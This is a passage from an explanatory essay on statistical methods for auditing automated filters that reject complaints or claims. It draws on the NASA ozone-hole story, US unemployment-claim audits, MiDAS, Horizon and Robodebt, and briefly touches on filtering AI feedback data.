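An agency that suspects a particular kind of rejection can examine more of that kind, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it closed 8,000 of the 9,000 complaints because they contradicted its records and 1,000 because they arrived late. It examines 150 of each and finds 3 valid complaints in the first group and 60 in the second. Simply adding these up gives 63 out of 300, or 21 percent, which would mean 1,890 wrongful rejections. But late complaints make up half of the sample and only a ninth of the rejections. The agency should scale up each group separately:

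(3/150 × 8,000) + (60/150 × 1,000) = 160 + 400 = 560

The filter therefore wrongly rejected about 6 percent of the complaints it closed, and most of the mistakes concern lateness.

The agency can also audit continuously by deciding at random whether to examine each complaint that the filter is about to close. The apple-tasting algorithm described earlier does this, and checks more often the more mistakes it has made. After 400 tastings, it would check one in ten rejections if it had made 3 mistakes, and one in four if it had made 24. Brantley and colleagues keep a separate count for each type of label because some types are much more common than others. An agency could keep a separate count for each reason it gives for closing a complaint, so that mistakes about lateness would lead to more checks only on complaints closed as late. It must also record the probability of each check, because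 a valid complaint that had a one-in-ten chance of being examined counts as ten in the final estimate.

Grant and Leslie study another approach, Thompson sampling. For each new item, the method randomly picks one of the possible relationships between the item's features and its true class that still fit the evidence, then acts as if that relationship were correct. The agency would sometimes examine a kind of complaint it knew little about, and would do so less often as evidence accumulated that such complaints weren't worth examining. In simulations, Thompson sampling performed better than earlier methods.

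With both approaches, the agency checks less often as it becomes more confident, so it may be slow to find a new fault after a software update. It can prevent this by setting a minimum rate of checking and restarting the counts after each major update.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, they have probably marked about a tenth of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and it can also estimate how many valid complaints an agency received.

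Suppose an advice charity has checked the documents of 200 people who complained to the agency and is satisfied that all 200 were right. The agency compares names and finds that it upheld 27 of these complaints, or 13.5 percent. If it upheld the same share of all valid complaints, its 540 upheld complaints imply a total of

540 × 200 / 27 = 4,000

If the agency had upheld 180 of the 200, the estimate would be 600. Chance can shift the estimate considerably when the overlap is only 27, but the 95 percent range, about 2,900 to 5,700, still excludes 600. The comparison takes little extra work because the charity has already done the examinations, though it needs its clients' permission to share their names.

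A bigger problem is that the two lists are rarely independent. The charity may help its clients write clear letters, which get through the filter more often. If the agency upholds 80 of the charity's 200 complaints for this reason, the estimate drops to 1,350, although the true number is still 4,000. The estimate can also be too high, when people turn to the charity because the agency has rejected their complaints. Suppose there are only 600 valid complaints, and the charity's list contains 50 of them, 10 that the agency upheld and 40 that it rejected. The estimate is then 540 × 50 / 10 = 2,700, more than four times the true number.

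Clerical errors also distort the result. If misspelled names hide 7 of the 27 matches, the estimate rises from 4,000 to 5,400. A third list, perhaps from a member of parliament's office, can reveal some kinds of dependence between the lists. But the estimate will still be too low if all three lists under-represent the same people, such as those who cannot read the agency's letters.

### Planting complaints with known answers

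An organisation can also write test complaints, some valid and some not, and send them through the normal feedback channel. Because it already knows which are valid, it can count the valid complaints the filter rejects and the invalid ones it accepts without investigating any of them. It can repeat the test easily and use it to check how the filter treats complaints written in a second language or with poor spelling.

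Test complaints can only cover faults that people have thought of. Suppose the 4,000 valid complaints in World B consist of 400 about known faults and 3,600 about a fault that nobody at the agency has noticed. The filter lets through 380 of the first group and 160 of the second, for a total of 540, which is the number the examiners upheld. Test complaints about the known faults would give an estimated detection rate of 95 percent, but the true rate is 13.5 percent.

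Testers can also accidentally remove a fault when they build a test case. To test TennCare's handling of an appeal like Carlissa Caudill's, a tester would have had to create a fictional member who received Supplemental Security Income. If the tester had entered that income correctly in TEDS, the test record would have included the fact missing from Caudill's record, and the test appeal would probably have succeeded.

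Staff may recognise test letters and take more care with them. Invented letters also tend to be clearer than real ones, which is one reason to doubt the perfect score that Britain's welfare department reported for its letter-sorting tool. Test letters are more useful after a repair, when the organisation can send in examples of the old fault to see whether the filter now lets them through.

### NASA's ozone readings

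Nobody can audit rejected complaints that the organisation has deleted. A popular story about NASA seems to show the danger. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, gives the usual version, in which NASA had programmed its computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range, and so missed the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until British scientists reported very low ozone there in May 1985.

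NASA kept the low ozone readings. Its Nimbus-7 satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and the software flagged any below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had ever made a reliable reading that low. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA about the story that the software had discarded these readings, and published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, who headed the ozone team by then, wrote that the software never simply threw data out. He blamed the myth on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

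According to McPeters, the team noticed a sudden rise in flags in the summer of 1984, while processing the readings from October 1983. It compared the satellite's figures with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. But the station's figures were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that new readings from the station that October confirmed the satellite's results. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

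One outside report did get lost. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to NASA about readings of around 200 units at their station and asked whether satellites could confirm them. The letter went to a NASA centre in Virginia, but a team in Maryland ran the satellite's ozone instruments, and there is no record that anyone in Virginia told that team about the letter. The team could not have answered immediately, because it had not yet processed that month's data. But the letter would have given it a second ground station to consult when the South Pole's figures seemed to contradict the satellite. Gavin Schmidt concludes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that poor communication between research groups caused more of the delay than excessive trust in algorithms.

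Joseph Farman, who led the British team, remembered it differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA's software had flagged about 70 percent of the October data but nobody was looking at the flags. NASA's version comes mainly from its own staff, though the conference summary supports it.

NASA had also seen a pattern in rejected readings years before. In *Discovering the ozone hole* (Kleespies, 2015), a former programmer on the ozone team recalls plotting where the software had failed to process readings from an earlier satellite in 1970 and 1971. The readings it had rejected as too low came mostly from over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour in 1978 without reaching a conclusion. Kleespies now regards those readings as an early sign of ozone loss, while Bhartia and McPeters say it was unclear at the time whether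 such values were real.

NASA could reprocess its original measurements after extending its method to lower ozone levels because it had kept them. An organisation that filters complaints can likewise make it possible to recheck rejected ones by storing each with its evidence, the reason for the rejection and the version of the filter that made it. It should also regularly check the number of rejections of each kind. Auditors can look first at any kind that has risen suddenly, although a rise does not show that the filter is wrong.

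### How American states audit refused unemployment claims

Since August 2001, every American state has had to investigate a random sample of the unemployment claims it refuses. These are original decisions rather than rejected complaints, but auditors pick them whether or not anyone appealed, so the sample includes mistakes that nobody complained about.

Each week a state samples three groups of refused claims: those refused for insufficient past earnings, for how the job ended, and for failure to meet a continuing requirement such as looking for work. It must draw at least 150 cases from each group a year. State investigators review the file and try to contact the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information. They check only the issue on which the state refused the claim. States completed about 23,000 of these investigations in the 2024 reporting year, according to the U.S.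 Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. To estimate the overall error rate, the department weights each week's result by the number of claims refused that week, as the agency in the earlier example weighted its two groups.

In the first national results, released in 2003, 14.7 percent of refusals for insufficient earnings were wrong, according to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers (NELP, 2015). The rate was 9.4 percent after excluding mistakes that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. So nearly two thirds of the errors had not been corrected, although some appeals may have been pending.

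More recent audits show large differences between states. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 11 percent of refusals for insufficient earnings were wrong in 2023, but 26 percent in California and 35 percent in Georgia. California's figure comes from 134 cases, so it could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low. Even so, it suggests that the state wrongly refused about 40,000 people that year.

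The audits can also help identify the causes of errors. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors in Georgia's refusals for insufficient earnings, though not every error changed the outcome. If an employer wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor, the worker's pay never reaches the state's wage records. An investigator who checked the refusal only against those records would find nothing wrong. The programme continues, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states instructions for completing the 2025 samples.

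### Could these audits have caught Michigan's fault?

This programme covered Michigan throughout the years when the state used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The Labor Department's *Supporting Statement B*, which describes the sampling rules as of 2024, puts refusals over unreported income and fraud in the third group. It is unclear how many of MiDAS's findings entered the sample at the time, since many concerned benefits paid years earlier.

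Suppose a tenth of the refusals in that group were MiDAS fraud findings. A year's sample of 150 would have contained about 15 of them. If the later reversal rate of 70 percent applied, 10 or 11 of those would have been wrong. An investigator who asked the employers for weekly pay could have discovered that averaging had created the mismatches. But those errors would have added only about 7 percentage points to the group's error rate, and that increase might not have stood out in a programme where rates of 10 to 15 percent are common. To see the pattern, someone would have had to group the errors by cause and notice ten of the same kind.

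The audits were less suited to catching the rule that treated silence as fraud. Investigators often fail to reach people whose claims the state refused. In the 2024 samples, they did not interview the claimant in 41 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the group. They usually completed the case anyway with evidence from employers and files, but an employer cannot say whether a former worker meant to deceive. The programme also judges errors by the state's law and official policies. Michigan's rules required a fraud finding when nobody answered, so an investigator who followed them might have marked the finding correct.

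Audits can create a similar problem. The state investigators also check a sample of paid claims. In the year to June 2023, they found errors in 25 percent of cases where the claimant had not returned the audit questionnaire, compared with 14 percent where the claimant had. People with something to hide may be less likely to reply, but failing to reply can also make someone ineligible, which may explain part of the difference.

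### Random checks on tax returns and AI feedback

Tax authorities use random audits for much the same reason. The US Internal Revenue Service normally audits returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample, including returns that the usual selection would have missed. The results help the agency estimate how much tax goes unpaid and improve its rules for choosing which returns to audit. Random audits burden honest taxpayers who did nothing to prompt them. Auditing rejected complaints is less of an imposition, because the people who complained had asked for their cases to be examined.

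For AI feedback, the closest published equivalents are one-off checks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and by Yeh and Li, who read 50 rejected comparisons. Fifty is enough to discover that a filter removes some good labels, but too few to measure how many accurately. If 5 of the 50 were good, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. A developer could get a more useful figure by drawing a sample every month, before deleting anything, and reporting the results separately for each language and subject.

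### When the auditor relies on the disputed record

Suppose all 3,460 wrongful rejections in World B result from one bad data source, and the auditor checks the 300 sampled complaints against that same source. The auditor will find no valid complaints and report, with 95 percent confidence, that the filter wrongly rejected at most 90, when the true number is about 38 times that. The confidence limit accounts for an unlucky sample, but it is valid only if every examination reached the right answer, so a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

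The Post Office's auditors counted a branch's cash by hand, then compared it with the balance that Horizon had calculated, so their audits confirmed shortfalls that were really errors in Horizon. An AI developer would have the same problem if it used one language model to check the ratings that a similar model had rejected. A person could instead look up the tax deadline on the tax authority's website, without relying on either model.

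An independent auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the system. For TennCare, the auditor could have checked the Social Security Administration's own records, and for MiDAS, the employer's weekly payslips. The outside source may also be wrong, as the South Pole station was, so the auditor should look for a third source when it contradicts a complaint.

The auditor should also speak to the complainant, who may know something that isn't in the file. At TennCare, for example, the file usually held only a call centre's notes of what the person said. Follow-up calls like those that India's grievance portal makes are much cheaper than full examinations, and an agency could use them to decide which closed complaints to sample more heavily. It should still examine some complaints from people who said they were satisfied. Someone who believed a false explanation, as Patrick Guyton might have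 when TennCare quoted him the wrong income limit, would have no reason to sound unhappy.

Cheaper methods of contact can miss more errors. In a 1991 pilot in four states, the Labor Department compared telephone and face-to-face investigations of paid claims. The telephone investigations cost about half as much, but in three of the states they found only 60 percent as much overpaid money. An auditor who recognised only 60 percent of the valid complaints in World B's sample would count 69 instead of 115 and estimate about 2,070 wrongful rejections instead of 3,460.

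Auditors also need some protection from the people whose work they check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System* (1987) requires each state's audit unit to be "independent of, and not accountable to" any unit it evaluates. The state must take appropriate official action on every error the auditors find. The federal government may not reward or punish states for reaching a particular error rate. This ban reduces the temptation to record mistakes as correct decisions, but it also gives states with high error rates less reason to lower them.

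These rules don't give auditors the power to stop a faulty system. A state can lose federal grants for failing to run the audits, but the auditors cannot suspend a program like MiDAS when they find errors. Australia's tribunal could cancel individual Robodebt debts but could not halt the scheme, and officials who knew about its rulings carried on. An organisation can make it harder to carry on despite known errors by agreeing on a limit in advance. For example, it could audit 100 rejections of each kind and stop the filter from closing any more of that kind if over 5 prove valid. This limit would stop the filter in about 1 in 2,000 audits if 1 percent of the rejections were wrong, and in 94 percent of audits if 10 percent were wrong. Somebody outside the unit that runs the filter would have to enforce the limit, because that unit will have to deal with the backlog.

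### The cost in examiners' time

Auditing rejected complaints takes time away from people with better complaints, and most of the rejected ones may be junk. The agency in the example can examine 1,000 complaints a year and upholds 54 percent of them. If it uses 300 of those examinations for an audit, it gives up about 162 upheld complaints. In World A, the audit finds only 2 valid complaints. This shows that the filter works well, but about 160 fewer people get a correction.

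But the first audit can be much smaller. If the agency examines 50 rejected complaints in place of 50 it would normally examine, it misses about 27 that it would have upheld. In World B, it would find about 19 valid complaints among the rejected 50, so it would uphold only 8 fewer than usual and would learn that the filter was failing. If it found none, it could rule out World B and conclude that at most 6 percent of its rejections were wrong. It could then decide whether a more exact figure was worth the time. The loss is even smaller if the agency skips the examinations it considers least promising instead of an average selection.

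The audit may also save examiners' time later. If examiners find that one fault caused most of the wrongful rejections, the agency can repair the decision system, and people will stop complaining about that fault. Using the same 50 examinations on ordinary complaints would correct more individual cases but could leave the fault in place for years.

Even 50 rejected reports may be too many for a small team to audit. A security report can take hours to investigate, and the curl project had to close its reporting channel for a month because it could not keep up. Such a team could audit ten instead. If none of the ten were valid, a quarter of all its rejections could still be wrong, but a filter as bad as the one in World B would produce that result less than 1 percent of the time.
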